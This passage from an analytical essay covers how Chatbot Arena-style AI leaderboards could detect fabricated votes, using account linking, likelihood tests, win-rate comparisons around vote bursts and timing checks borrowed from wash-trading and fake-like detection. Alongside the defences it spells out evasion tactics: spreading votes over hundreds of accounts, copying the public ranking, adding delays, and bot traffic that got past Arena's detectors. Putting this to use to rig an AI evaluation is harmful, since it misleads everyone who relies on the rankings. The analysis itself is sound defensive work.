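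The wider count also hints that account 6, which belongs to a fan of A, differs from the linked accounts. The fan always voted for A but had nothing against B, and picked B in two of the four battles without A. Four battles are far too few to establish a difference, and a more hostile fan might have voted against B as well.

Real accounts give investigators less evidence. The average user in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' data cast 3.5 votes. With 129 models and random pairing, such a user has about a 5% chance of ever voting in a battle that includes a particular model. A few votes rarely form a pattern, so investigators have to pool accounts. Fleisig and colleagues warn that manipulation remains difficult to detect when an attacker spreads it across a group.

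### Why the links have to come first

Investigators should use evidence other than the votes to decide which accounts belong together before they test how those accounts voted, because otherwise the test is circular.

Suppose 10,000 honest voters each judge six battles that include A, with a 50% chance of picking A each time. About 156 of them will pick A all six times by chance. An investigator who groups accounts by their support for A will put these 156 together. Any three of them have voted for A 18 times out of 18, which would have a 1-in-262,144 chance of happening if the three had been chosen at random. But the investigator chose them because they voted that way, so their agreement is not evidence of collusion.

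The same mistake would spoil the example with six voters. Grouping the accounts by their votes for A would replace account 3 with the fan's account and produce 18 out of 18, making the wrong group look more suspicious than the right one.

Votes can still help investigators decide where to look. If they pick out the voters who favoured A in one month and check how those people vote the next month, the ones who favoured A by luck will choose it about half the time. This check can rule out luck, but it can't rule out loyal fans, because they will keep voting for A.

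Sirolly and colleagues had a similar problem with the Polymarket clusters they built partly from the trades themselves. They avoided most of it by using transfers of money between wallets. They chose which wallets to examine by their similar trading volumes and starting dates, but the transfers could still have failed to connect those wallets.

Wash traders make these transfers because they need to reuse their money. If wallet A sells shares to B, A has the cash and B has the shares. For C to buy the shares without new money, A has to send its cash to C. One group tried hard to disguise these transfers by running 81 chains of wallets in parallel. Each wallet usually traded for less than a day, then sent its funds through several non-trading wallets to the next trading wallet. Only 1,823 of the scheme's 12,036 wallets traded, but the researchers could still trace the money.

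Votes are free, so dishonest voters have no money to pass between accounts. A developer may pay the people it hires, but the payments would go through a bank or a contractor, where Arena can't see them. Like transfers, addresses, devices and creation times are independent of the votes, but they show only that accounts have something in common. A chain of transfers comes much closer to showing that one person controls all the accounts.

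### What random assignment adds

Votes have one advantage over trades, because Arena draws the models for each battle at random and so knows how often an account should meet any particular model. No exchange has a comparable figure for how often two strangers should trade, since that depends on prices, timing and the number of people in the market. Victor and Weintraud therefore had to choose how many times a group could recur before they treated it as suspicious.

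The known odds give a baseline for what each account should see. If a model appears in a fraction $q$ of battles, an account that starts $n$ battles should meet it about $qn$ times, whoever controls the account. A dishonest voter can't change these odds, but if he abandons most battles without his target, the target will appear in far more than a fraction $q$ of the battles he votes in.

Even a few votes can reveal this. An account might have three votes, all from battles that included the same target. With 129 models and equal odds, the target appears in 2 of every 129 battles. If the voter decided which battles to finish without regard to the models in them, the chance that all three included the target is (2/129)³, or about 1 in 268,000. The choice of winner is much weaker evidence, since an honest voter would pick the target over three equally good opponents one time in eight. The 1 in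 268,000 figure applies only if investigators named the target before they looked. If they searched hundreds of thousands of accounts for any recurring model, they would find some matches by chance.

However, models often have unequal odds of appearing in a battle. Singh and colleagues estimated that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles in early 2025, while the highest figure for a model from the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. These daily peaks are rough because they come from only about 5,800 battles over three months. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. If a model appears in 34% of battles, about one in 25 honest accounts would encounter it in all of their first three votes.

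A fair test therefore has to use the odds that applied at the time of each battle. Arena can presumably look these up, but outsiders can only estimate them because Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't give the figures.

Honest people may also abandon battles because of the models, for example when one is slow or refuses to answer, so the mix of models in the battles they finish won't match the assignment odds exactly. Investigators would need records from many ordinary voters to learn how large the difference usually is. Random assignment also means that accounts active over the same period should see much the same mix of models, so investigators can compare a linked group with everyone else without worrying that one group was shown better models.

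An attacker can pass this check by voting in every battle, because the votes then cover exactly the models Arena drew. Investigators would have to look at which answers the account preferred, and they can't infer from random assignment what an honest voter would have chosen.

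## Can an account's votes be tested against those of honest voters?

Investigators can compare an account with honest voters by looking at which battles it votes on and which answers it picks. Both comparisons work against careless attackers, sometimes after only a few votes. A careful attacker can pass them by voting in every battle, imitating other voters whenever the target model is absent, and spreading the votes over several hundred accounts. But investigators can still detect the favouritism by combining the votes of accounts they have already linked by other evidence.

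### Which battles an account votes on

Arena had more than 190 models when Min and colleagues studied it, so they put the chance that a battle includes any particular one at about 1%. An honest account with 100 votes should therefore have voted on the target model about once. If each battle includes the target with probability $q$, the chance that at least $k$ of an account's $n$ votes involve it is

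$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

At $q = 0.01$, the probability that the target appears in 10 or more of an honest voter's 100 votes is about 8 in 100 million. An attacker who votes only when the target appears is far more conspicuous, because all 100 votes involve it. Even an attacker who casts nine other votes for each vote on the target reaches 10 in 100.

The answer depends heavily on $q$. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes a program that sent 100 prompts to the live site in October 2024. Two yi-lightning models, released two days later, wrote 20% of the responses, split evenly between them. Since each battle has two responses, each model appeared in roughly 20 of the 100 battles. At that rate, 99.8% of honest accounts with 100 votes would have voted at least 10 times in battles that included a given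 one of the two models.

If Arena recorded abandoned battles, it could test an account's votes without relying on how often it was sampling the target at the time, because the test would use only the battles that the account was shown. Suppose an account started 200 battles, met the target in three, and voted in only those three. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three battles out of 200, so an account that voted in three battles without regard to the models would choose those three about once in 1.3 million tries.

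The same reasoning applies to attackers who also vote against the target's rivals. In the selective attack that Cho and Kim simulated, the attacker voted whenever the target or one of the three leading models appeared, which was in about one battle in 7. If investigators chose the four models in advance, the chance that an honest account's ten votes would all come from such battles would be about 1 in 280 million. Investigators could choose a suspected target and the models just above it.

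An attacker can defeat all these checks by voting in every battle, and doing so doesn't increase the number of battles he needs. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared what an attacker might do when the target model was absent from a battle. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles if he didn't vote in those cases, 192,000 if he picked a winner at random, and 194,000 if he declared a tie. The researchers found no clear advantage for any of these options.

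Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. This would end the easiest form of the attack, in which every vote goes to the target. It would also remove the evidence that abandoned battles provide, but give investigators many more votes to examine. Visitors who only want free answers might then click at random, which would also distort the rankings. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing 10% of the votes in a set of about 55,000 with random ones moved two of three models by five places.

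### Chatbot Arena's original test

Once an account votes in every battle, investigators have to look at which answers it prefers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the leaderboard's methods, describes a first attempt at this, which treated each IP address as a user and compared every vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models.

They recorded a vote as $H' = 1$ if the user preferred the second model in the pair and 0 if the user preferred the first. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of past results for that pair, vote $i$ receives the score

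$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ with } h \ge H'_i}{|\mathcal{H}| + 1}$$

A vote for a second model that rarely wins gets a low score. After $j$ votes, the test combines the scores by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

If an honest user's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M_j$ would average $2j$ and follow a chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. The test checks $M_j$ at five random points in a user's first 100 votes. It flags the user if $M_j$ at any of these points exceeds a threshold that an honest user's would exceed with probability $\alpha/5$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the leaderboard will accept. Dividing by five allows for the five checks, and choosing the points at random stops users from timing their misbehaviour around them.

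To try the test, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 anomalous users, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times or entered gibberish, and compared them with 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. *Chatbot Arena* gives the full results for two settings.

| Accepted false alarm rate, α | Anomalous users caught | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

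The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this appears to be the share of flags that were correct. At the stricter setting, 13 of 14 flags were correct, but the test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. At the looser setting, it caught 84%. The users it missed had behaved normally some of the time.

These 25 users were not selected for favouring a model, so the results don't show whether the test would catch a self-dealing voter. The published formula suggests that it often wouldn't. A vote for the first model in a pair always scores 1, because every past result is at least 0, and the logarithm of 1 adds nothing to $M_j$. If the target comes second and usually wins about half its battles, a vote for it scores about 0.5 and adds about 1.4. The threshold after $j$ votes is above $2j$, so an account could vote for such a target indefinitely without crossing it. If a third of past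 votes were ties and counted as half a win, each vote for the target would add about 2.2, still too little to cross the threshold within 100 votes. Investigators with a particular target in mind could partly fix this by recording every vote according to whether the target won.

Short-lived accounts also escape. An account that stops after three votes has only about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five checks.

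Chiang and colleagues called their procedure heuristic. They also tried versions based on e-values, a newer statistical tool that would handle repeated checks more rigorously, but those versions were too weak at detecting anomalous users. *SciArena* (2025), a paper on a voting leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, adopted the original procedure.

### The likelihood test

Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed a test that considers all of an account's votes at once. It starts from past votes, which show how often honest users prefer one model to another. Assuming that votes are independent, the probability that an honest user would have cast the sequence of votes $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is

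$$L(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

The test statistic is $T(x) = -2\ln L(x)$, which is larger for less likely sequences. To find out how large is suspicious, the leaderboard simulates $m$ honest users and counts how many of their sequences, $s^1$ to $s^m$, are at least as unlikely as the account's:

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{T(s^j) \ge T(x)\}$$

The test flags the account if $p$ is below 0.01.

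Suppose an account votes in three battles, and honest users prefer the stronger model 80% of the time in each. If the account picks the weaker model all three times, $L$ is 0.2³, or 0.008. Only 0.8% of simulated users would do the same, so the test flags the account. If it picks the weaker model twice, $p$ is about 0.10 and the account passes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tried the test on public Arena data against two attackers who always voted for the target model when it appeared. The test could identify the attacker who voted at random in all other battles, but the one who followed the published ranking in those battles easily avoided detection.

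Random votes stand out because honest voters usually prefer the better model. If two models are 100 points apart, honest voters pick the stronger one 64% of the time, while a random voter picks it 50%. By a rough calculation, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would need about 65 such votes to have an even chance of catching the random voter. If the models are only 26 points apart, as first and tenth place are on Arena's text leaderboard, the test would need nearly 1,000. Fleisig and colleagues' simple strategy would be much easier to catch, because the attacker always picks the weaker model when the target is absent. Five such votes between models 100 points apart would be enough to catch it.

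Votes for the target may add nothing to the evidence. If the target is as good as its opponents, an honest voter has a 50% chance of picking either side, so every sequence of seven votes has the same probability, 1/128. An account that picks the target seven times out of seven gets the same $T$ as one that picks it three times, and $p$ is 1 for both. The test measures how unlikely the votes are but ignores which model they favour, so it has little chance of detecting an attacker who copies the ranking in all other battles.

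The test would also miss an attacker who always picks the higher-rated model, because that gives the lowest possible $T$ and the test flags only high values. Honest people often prefer the weaker model's answer. In 20 battles between models 100 points apart, an honest voter would pick the higher-rated model every time only about once in 7,500 tries. A leaderboard could catch this attacker by flagging unusually low values too. The attacker could then pick the weaker model as often as the published ratings predict, which would make these votes look the same as honest ones.

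### Publishing slightly wrong ratings

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that the leaderboard catch copiers by adding small random errors to the ratings it publishes and keeping the true ratings private. Honest voters judge the answers, so their votes fit the true ratings, whereas a copier's votes fit the published ones.

Investigators then know how both an honest voter and a copier would behave, so they can calculate a likelihood ratio:

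$$\Lambda(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{copier})}{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})}$$

They flag the account if the ratio is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that no other test with the same false alarm rate would catch more copiers.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the leaderboard scores one 20 points above the other. An honest voter picks the overrated model 50% of the time, while a copier, who votes as the published scores predict, picks it 52.9% of the time. Each vote for the overrated model multiplies the likelihood ratio of copier to honest voter by about 1.06, and each vote for the other model multiplies it by about 0.94. These changes are so small that investigators would need about 1,600 votes on such pairs for an even chance of catching the copier at a 1% false alarm rate. If the scoring error were 100 points,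 they would need only about 70.

But errors of 100 points would change the order of the closely matched models at the top of the ranking. In experiments by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, larger errors improved detection but also moved models further from their true ranks.

A copier could also get around the errors. If each user saw different errors, an attacker with 100 accounts could average the published ratings across them and reduce the errors by a factor of ten. If everyone saw the same errors, the attacker could calculate better ratings from the voting records that Arena has released. The attacker could also have a language model judge the answers, which requires no ratings.

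Anyone who builds this test should also check how it calculates the probability that an honest user votes for a given model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues multiply the model's chances of beating every other model, which gives the chance of beating all of them. But a model faces only one opponent in each battle, so averaging its chances over opponents would be more accurate. With three equally good models, multiplying gives each a probability of 1/4, although each should win a third of randomly drawn battles.

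### Suspensions, filters and voter ratings

Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own simulated attacks. The simplest discards a user's next 200 votes after the user makes the same choice 100 times in a row, counting abstention as a choice. This removed 80% of the gain in rank when the attacker abstained until the target model appeared. If 129 models were equally likely to appear, about one in five waits for the target would last at least 100 battles, so such an attacker would trigger the rule often. But an attacker can avoid the rule by voting at random in other battles or by changing accounts before the hundredth abstention.

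They also ran the likelihood test, which detected attackers who voted at random in battles without the target. It also detected one version of their own method, in which the attacker uses the full voting records to choose the most helpful result in every battle. When that attacker cast about 20% of its votes as a normal user would, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. Another version, which uses only the published ratings, was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

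The third defence filters votes by their result, regardless of who cast them. It discards any vote in which a model loses despite a predicted chance of winning above a set limit. With the limit at 90%, Min and colleagues' two methods raised a model by 10 and 9 places. Lowering the limit to 70% reduced these gains only to 6 and 7 places.

The filter fails to protect battles between closely rated models. A predicted chance of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 147 points, so the filter would not remove any vote between two of Arena's top ten models. In the battles it does cover, it also removes sincere votes, up to 30% of them when the ratings are closest. Because every discarded vote is a loss for the stronger model, the filter would push the ratings further apart even if nobody were cheating.

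*am-ELO* (2025) takes the gentler approach of estimating each voter's ability along with the models' ratings. The paper reports that this identifies anomalous voters and makes the ratings more stable. Its measure of ability mainly reflects how well a voter distinguishes between models and how consistently the voter agrees with other people. An attacker who followed the public ranking in most battles would probably score well on both.

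Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for accounts whose votes always improve one model's position, which comes closest to testing for the fraud itself. An investigator would recalculate the ratings with each vote and with the opposite vote, and count how often the account's choice helped that model. If honest votes help a given model half the time, an honest account would have about a one-in-a-million chance of helping it with 20 votes out of 20.

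The proposal is weaker when investigators don't know which model to suspect. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 models, and an honest account with seven votes would by chance have helped about three of them with every vote. After 20 votes, the expected number falls to 0.0004. Investigators therefore need a much longer voting record before they can search all the models for one that an account favours. Fleisig and colleagues also note that users can avoid detection by manipulating only some of their votes.

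### Honest voters disagree

Every test of preference needs an estimate of how an honest voter would vote, and honest voters ask different questions. Chiang and colleagues compared an early version of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on samples of 30 prompts from different topics, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations.

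Suppose GPT-4 wins 80% of battles between these models over all topics, but a voter who asks only about films picks each model in 10 of 20 battles. The likelihood test would give this voter a $p$ of about 0.003 and flag an honest account. Investigators could avoid this mistake by comparing votes on similar prompts, but they would have fewer past votes to use.

An attacker can exploit the same differences without voting dishonestly. When Fleisig and colleagues added votes from battles in Hungarian, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. An attacker could ask questions in Hungarian and vote sincerely. Comparing these votes with other votes in Hungarian would reveal nothing unusual, because the attacker manipulates the ranking through the choice of prompts.

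People also disagree about individual answers. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles carefully and found that Arena's voters agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Agreement can be far lower on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement on any quality was at most 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

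Investigators therefore can't treat an unusual choice between two answers as a sign of fraud, and attackers can use open-ended prompts to disguise their votes. Zhao and colleagues suggest ranking the models by each user's votes and comparing those rankings across users, because people tend to agree more about models overall than about single answers. But ranking models from one user's votes would require far more votes than most users cast.

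### How much one account can do unnoticed

If investigators suspect a particular target, they can count how often an account votes for it. If honest voters would pick the target half the time, the chance that an honest voter picks it $k$ times in a row is $1/2^k$. At a 1% threshold, seven straight votes would be enough to flag an account (1/128, or about 0.8%), but six would not (1/64, or about 1.6%).

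An attacker who casts at most six votes for the target from each account will never trigger this test. At that limit, the simulated attack that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place with 3,127 votes would need 522 accounts.

Ties make the test somewhat stronger. About 35% of the votes in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' data were ties, so an honest voter who is equally likely to prefer either model would vote for the target only about 33% of the time. The probability of five straight votes for it would be 0.4%, so an attacker would have to stop at four per account and need 782 accounts.

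Each account must also pass the test of which battles it votes on. With 129 equally likely models, the chance that six votes all involve the same named target is about 1 in 72 billion. To raise the probability of six votes involving the target above the 1% threshold, the account needs roughly 120 votes in total. Across 522 accounts, that is more than 60,000 votes, about 20 times as many as the attack itself requires. The extra votes take little effort because the attacker has to start about 206,000 battles anyway, and they look normal if they follow the public ranking.

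The attacker could use fewer accounts by sometimes voting against the target. An account that votes in 100 battles with the target can pick it 62 times and still pass the test at the 1% level. That is 12 more wins than expected from an honest voter, compared with 3 more for an account that stops after six straight votes for the target. About 130 accounts would then have the same effect as the 522. But each account would have to wait for the target to appear 100 times, so the attack would take about 860,000 battles instead of 206,000.

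Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough resources, who could hire many people to vote normally most of the time. They measure a defence by how many malicious votes an account can cast before the defence detects it, since the attacker needs more accounts when that number is lower.

### Adding linked accounts together

Splitting votes across accounts stops working if investigators can link the accounts using evidence other than the votes. If an honest voter would choose the target half the time, the probability of six straight votes for it from one account is 1/64. Two such accounts together have 12 straight votes, which have a probability of 1/4,096. For ten accounts, the probability is about one in a billion billion.

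For a group whose battles were not all even, investigators can use the ratings to calculate the probability $p_i$ that an honest voter would pick the target in battle $i$. If the group picked it $W$ times, then

$$z = \frac{W - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)}}$$

measures how far the total is above the honest expectation, in standard deviations. With enough votes, an honest group would exceed 2.33 about 1% of the time. Investigators should leave the suspected group's votes out when they calculate the ratings. Otherwise the fabricated votes would raise the target's rating, and the group's support for it would look more reasonable than it was.

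Pooling also exposes attackers who occasionally vote against the target. Suppose ten linked accounts each picked the target in three of four even battles. An honest voter would pick it at least three times 31% of the time, so no single account looks suspicious. Together, the accounts picked it 30 times out of 40, and the probability that honest voters would pick it at least that often is about 1 in 900.

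Investigators need to add up the votes from all ten accounts before calculating a probability. If they instead combined the 31% from each account by Fisher's method, they would get a probability of about 28% and miss the pattern. The method assumes that results vary continuously, but an account with four votes can produce only five different totals, so the method loses most of the information.

The same approach works for the choice of battles. An account with 120 votes would normally have about two on the target, but it can have six and still barely pass. Ten such accounts would together have 60 votes on the target when the expected number is about 19, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. To pass this test, the attacker would have to vote in nearly every battle.

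If investigators could link all 522 accounts, the attacker could add very few votes without being detected. The group's 3,127 votes for the target are about 1,560 more than an honest group would have cast in the same battles. To stay below a $z$ of 2.33, the group could cast only about 65 more than an honest one, or 4% of the extra votes the attack needs.

The evidence is weaker when a group of linked accounts includes honest voters. Suppose investigators group 100 accounts because they share a university's network, but only ten belong to the attacker. Each account has cast six votes in even battles involving the target. The attacker's accounts pick the target all 60 times, and the others pick it about 270 times out of 540, for a total of about 330 out of 600. If every account were honest, the chance of a total at least that high would be about 0.8%, compared with about one in a billion billion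 for the attacker's 60 out of 60.

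## Can the timing and volume of votes separate fabricated support from real interest?

A wash trader wants to raise trading volume, usually without moving the price, while a dishonest voter wants to raise the target model's rating, preferably with few votes. A sudden jump in a model's vote count is therefore weak evidence of fraud, especially as launches and Arena's own decisions also cause such jumps. A burst of votes is more suspicious if the model beats the same opponents more often during the burst than before it. Timing can also expose accounts that work together, as it has on Facebook and GitHub, but nobody appears to have published a test of this method on leaderboard votes.

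### More votes at the same win rate

Suppose a model has met opponent $j$ in $n_j$ battles and won $w_j$ of them. If the opponents' ratings are settled, the Bradley–Terry model gives it the rating $R$ that solves

$$\sum_j w_j = \sum_j n_j\, P_j(R)$$

where $P_j(R)$ is the predicted chance of beating opponent $j$. If the model's votes quadruple and its win rate against each opponent stays the same, both sides of the equation quadruple and the same $R$ still solves it. Only the uncertainty changes. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, so going from 1,000 votes to 4,000 cuts it from 11 points to 5.5.

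An attack can also succeed with little extra volume. Twenty fabricated wins would lift a new model with 1,000 votes by about 7 points while adding only 2% to its vote count. In the simulated attack that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first, the 3,127 fabricated votes added 6.6% to the model's total. An attacker running one battle per minute would have cast about 22 of these votes a day.

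Mongardini and Mei's rule for meme coins flags a surge in volume without a change in price. The equivalent rule for a leaderboard would flag a surge in votes without a change in rating. It would therefore wrongly flag a popular model whose rating had settled, and it would miss both of these attacks.

Vote volume alone has some value to a developer because a public model needs 1,000 votes to be listed. If Arena tested the model before release, its current policy (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*) is also to mark the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Extra votes would help a model reach both thresholds sooner, but they would not raise its rating unless they also raised its win rate.

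### Why bursts are normal

A model's weekly vote count depends on how many battles visitors start, what share of those battles include the model, and how often visitors vote in them.

A launch can bring in many more visitors. Google's image model nano-banana joined Arena's image leaderboards on 26 August 2025. A week later, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the extra traffic had reached the section for models that interpret images, where people were asking for pictures that those models could not generate. Arena had to filter out those prompts. Launches also overlap. Arena added five models to its text leaderboard on 25 September 2026.

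Arena decides how often each model appears. Its current policy typically gives public models equal chances of selection, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April version mentioned sampling new and leading models more often. Arena has dropped that mention, but the current wording still allows the practice. If Arena raised a model's share of battles from 1% to 20%, the model would collect votes 20 times as fast with no increase in visitors. Zhao and colleagues assumed that Arena had similarly raised the share of two unreleased models, which wrote a fifth of the answers their program received in 2024.

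Arena's reweighting of battles keeps this extra exposure from biasing the model's score, but it doesn't remove fabricated votes.

Vote counts can also jump because Arena changes what it counts. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles, and on 12 May it started including the votes from those battles in the rankings. Arena said this would meaningfully increase daily votes. It also planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so a model's total could rise from votes cast weeks earlier.

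The new votes differed from the old ones in other ways. The prompts were longer and harder, and voters tended to favour the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases. An outsider who didn't know about the change could have mistaken the same-company advantage for developers voting for their own models.

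### Comparing win rates before, during and after a burst

A fairer test is whether the target model wins more often than its earlier record predicts. Investigators should compare results against the same opponents, because a model that meets weaker opponents will win more often without any fraud. They should also divide wins by all battles shown, including those that visitors abandon. This corrects for Arena showing the model more often, and it detects attackers who finish every battle that includes the target.

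In an invented example, the target meets only two opponents, A and B. Visitors vote in half of their battles and never declare a tie. For 20 weeks, the target appears in 2,000 battles a week, half against each opponent. It wins 45% of the votes against A and 65% against B. In the burst week that follows, Arena shows ordinary visitors the target in 4,000 battles, three-quarters of them against B. The last column adds an attacker who meets the target 200 times and votes for it every time.

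| | 20 weeks before | Burst week, honest votes only | Burst week with 200 fabricated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles shown against A | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Battles shown against B | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,150 |
| Wins over A | 4,500 | 225 | 275 |
| Wins over B | 6,500 | 975 | 1,125 |
| Wins per 100 votes | 55 | 60 | 63.6 |
| Wins over A per 100 battles shown | 22.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Wins over B per 100 battles shown | 32.5 | 32.5 | 35.7 |

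The number of votes at least doubles in both versions of the burst week, so a volume alarm would go off either way. The overall win rate is also misleading. In the honest version, it rises from 55% to 60% only because the target meets B more often. Only the last two rows distinguish the honest week from the dishonest one.

At the earlier rates, the target should have won 1,050 × 0.225 + 3,150 × 0.325 = 1,260 of the battles in the last column. It won 1,400, an excess of 140. Allowing for chance in both periods, the standard deviation is about 31.5, so the excess is 4.4 standard deviations. An honest burst would produce an excess that large less than once in 200,000 tries. Without a record of abandoned battles, the excess would be 3.3 standard deviations, which an honest burst would produce about once in 2,200 tries.

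If honest voters were simply keener to vote, wins and losses per battle shown would both rise. In this example, losses fall slightly.

The attacker can't avoid detection by spreading his 200 votes over 200 accounts, because the test doesn't use account information. Voting in every other battle as well doesn't help him either. But he may avoid detection by casting fewer votes. With 100 fabricated votes, the excess falls to 2.2 standard deviations, just short of the 2.33 needed at a 1% false alarm rate. Casting 100 votes instead of 200 would reduce the target's rating gain from about 2.6 points to about 1.3, which could still be enough to pass a close rival.

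Win rates after the burst help investigators interpret the change. If they stay high, the developer may have improved the model, or the model's audience may have changed for good. If they drop back, the cause was temporary. It could have been an attacker who has since stopped, or fans who came for the launch and left. An attacker can stop voting and still benefit because his votes stay in the record unless Arena removes them.

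The test is hardest to use just after a launch because a new model has no earlier record, and this is also when fabricated votes have the most effect. Investigators could compare the launch weeks with later ones or, if Arena tested the model under a codename, compare its results before and after release. But scores based on few votes vary a lot by chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in March 2025, and one scored 1,052 while the other scored 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

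Early voters may also differ from later ones. Two weeks after listing OpenAI's gpt-image-2, Arena updated the model's score and said the new score reflected Arena's full user base. Investigators can partly allow for such changes by comparing similar prompts and checking whether other models' win rates moved in the same week. A change in who votes should affect several models, unless the new voters came to support one in particular.

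An attacker may also vote against the target's closest rivals, so the same comparison should cover those rivals' results against all other models. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on leaderboard data, so the example shows only how it would work under simple conditions.

### The timing of one account's votes

Votes cast too quickly or at regular intervals might reveal that an account is fabricating support. Researchers have tested Arena's voting records for which answers an account prefers, but not for when it votes. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", but did not say whether it considers timing.

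TTS Arena, a voting leaderboard for text-to-speech models, gives each vote a risk score based on timing, voting patterns, device and network, according to its *Voting* page. It records high-risk votes but leaves them out of the public ratings. It also looks for groups of accounts that share an internet address or device and all favour one model. The page gives no figures for how many dishonest votes these checks catch or how many honest ones they exclude.

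The simplest measure is the number of seconds between an answer and a vote. At 250 words a minute, someone needs nearly two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers. Someone who votes after three seconds can't have read both answers in full, but the vote may still be honest, because one answer may be obviously broken or the voter may only want to check the result of a calculation.

An attacker can easily add a delay before each vote. If he votes only when the target appears, waiting two and a half minutes before each of 3,127 votes adds about five days to an attack that already takes 143 days. If he also votes in every other battle to look normal, the waiting adds more than 300 days, although he could divide it among many accounts. TTS Arena blocks the vote until the visitor has listened to enough of both recordings, so some delay is unavoidable there.

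Arena's random pairing can hide an automated voter from a check for regular gaps between votes. Suppose a program starts a battle exactly once a minute but votes only when the target model appears, which happens at random in 2 of every 129 battles. The gaps between its votes average about 65 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 64. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.99, almost the same as for trades that arrive independently. The regularity is visible only in the program's battle start times, including those of battles it abandons.

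Most accounts don't vote often enough for such a test. Users cast an average of 3.5 votes, which leaves only two or three gaps between votes to measure. A high vote count isn't suspicious in itself, since Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

These tests are still needed even when a site has automated checks for bots. The program that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site got past both bot detectors Arena was using, one from Cloudflare and one from Google.

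Repeated prompts are another possible sign of automation. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest rejecting prompts that have been used before, or giving those votes less weight. An outside attacker would then need a new detector for every battle, which would cost roughly $450,000 over the 206,000-battle attack. But a developer with a log of its own model's answers would pay nothing extra.

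TTS Arena goes further and counts a vote only if the prompt comes unchanged from its own random selection and nobody has used it before, so an attacker can't choose a prompt that helps identify the target. But the rule also excludes every prompt that visitors write themselves, and Arena's rankings depend on those prompts.

### Accounts that act together

Facebook has used timing to find fake "likes" on its Pages, the profiles that businesses and public figures use to reach followers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that looks for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages at around the same times. It flags a group when it finds at least $n$ accounts that each liked most of the same set of at least $m$ Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within a short window. Each Page has its own window, so the method can still flag a group that waits a few months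 between Pages.

The researchers illustrate this with limits of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages without forming a suspicious group, but then only 19 could like each additional Page within a week. With 100 Pages to promote, this simple strategy would deliver 5,824 likes at once, compared with 100,000 without the limits.

Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the method had caught in February 2013 and found deceit in all of them. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions and five from fake accounts, so the method can find real people's accounts acting under someone else's control. In tests with attacks planted in artificial data, the method found nearly all the large attacks with no false alarms, but it often missed those at the minimum size.

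The four unrestricted Pages are a serious problem for leaderboards because a developer may want to promote only one model, whereas a seller of fake likes has many customers. If models took the place of Pages, the method would never flag a group that voted only for that one model. Investigators could instead look for accounts that share several unusual prompts or internet addresses at around the same times. Beutel and colleagues say that their method could use other information in this way, such as the internet addresses from which people write product reviews.

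A later system called SynchroTrap takes this approach. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, treat two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an internet address, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

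where $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$. If two accounts each perform 10 actions and 8 of them match, the similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. The system joins similar accounts into groups and discards those with fewer than 200 members, which are more likely to be innocent.

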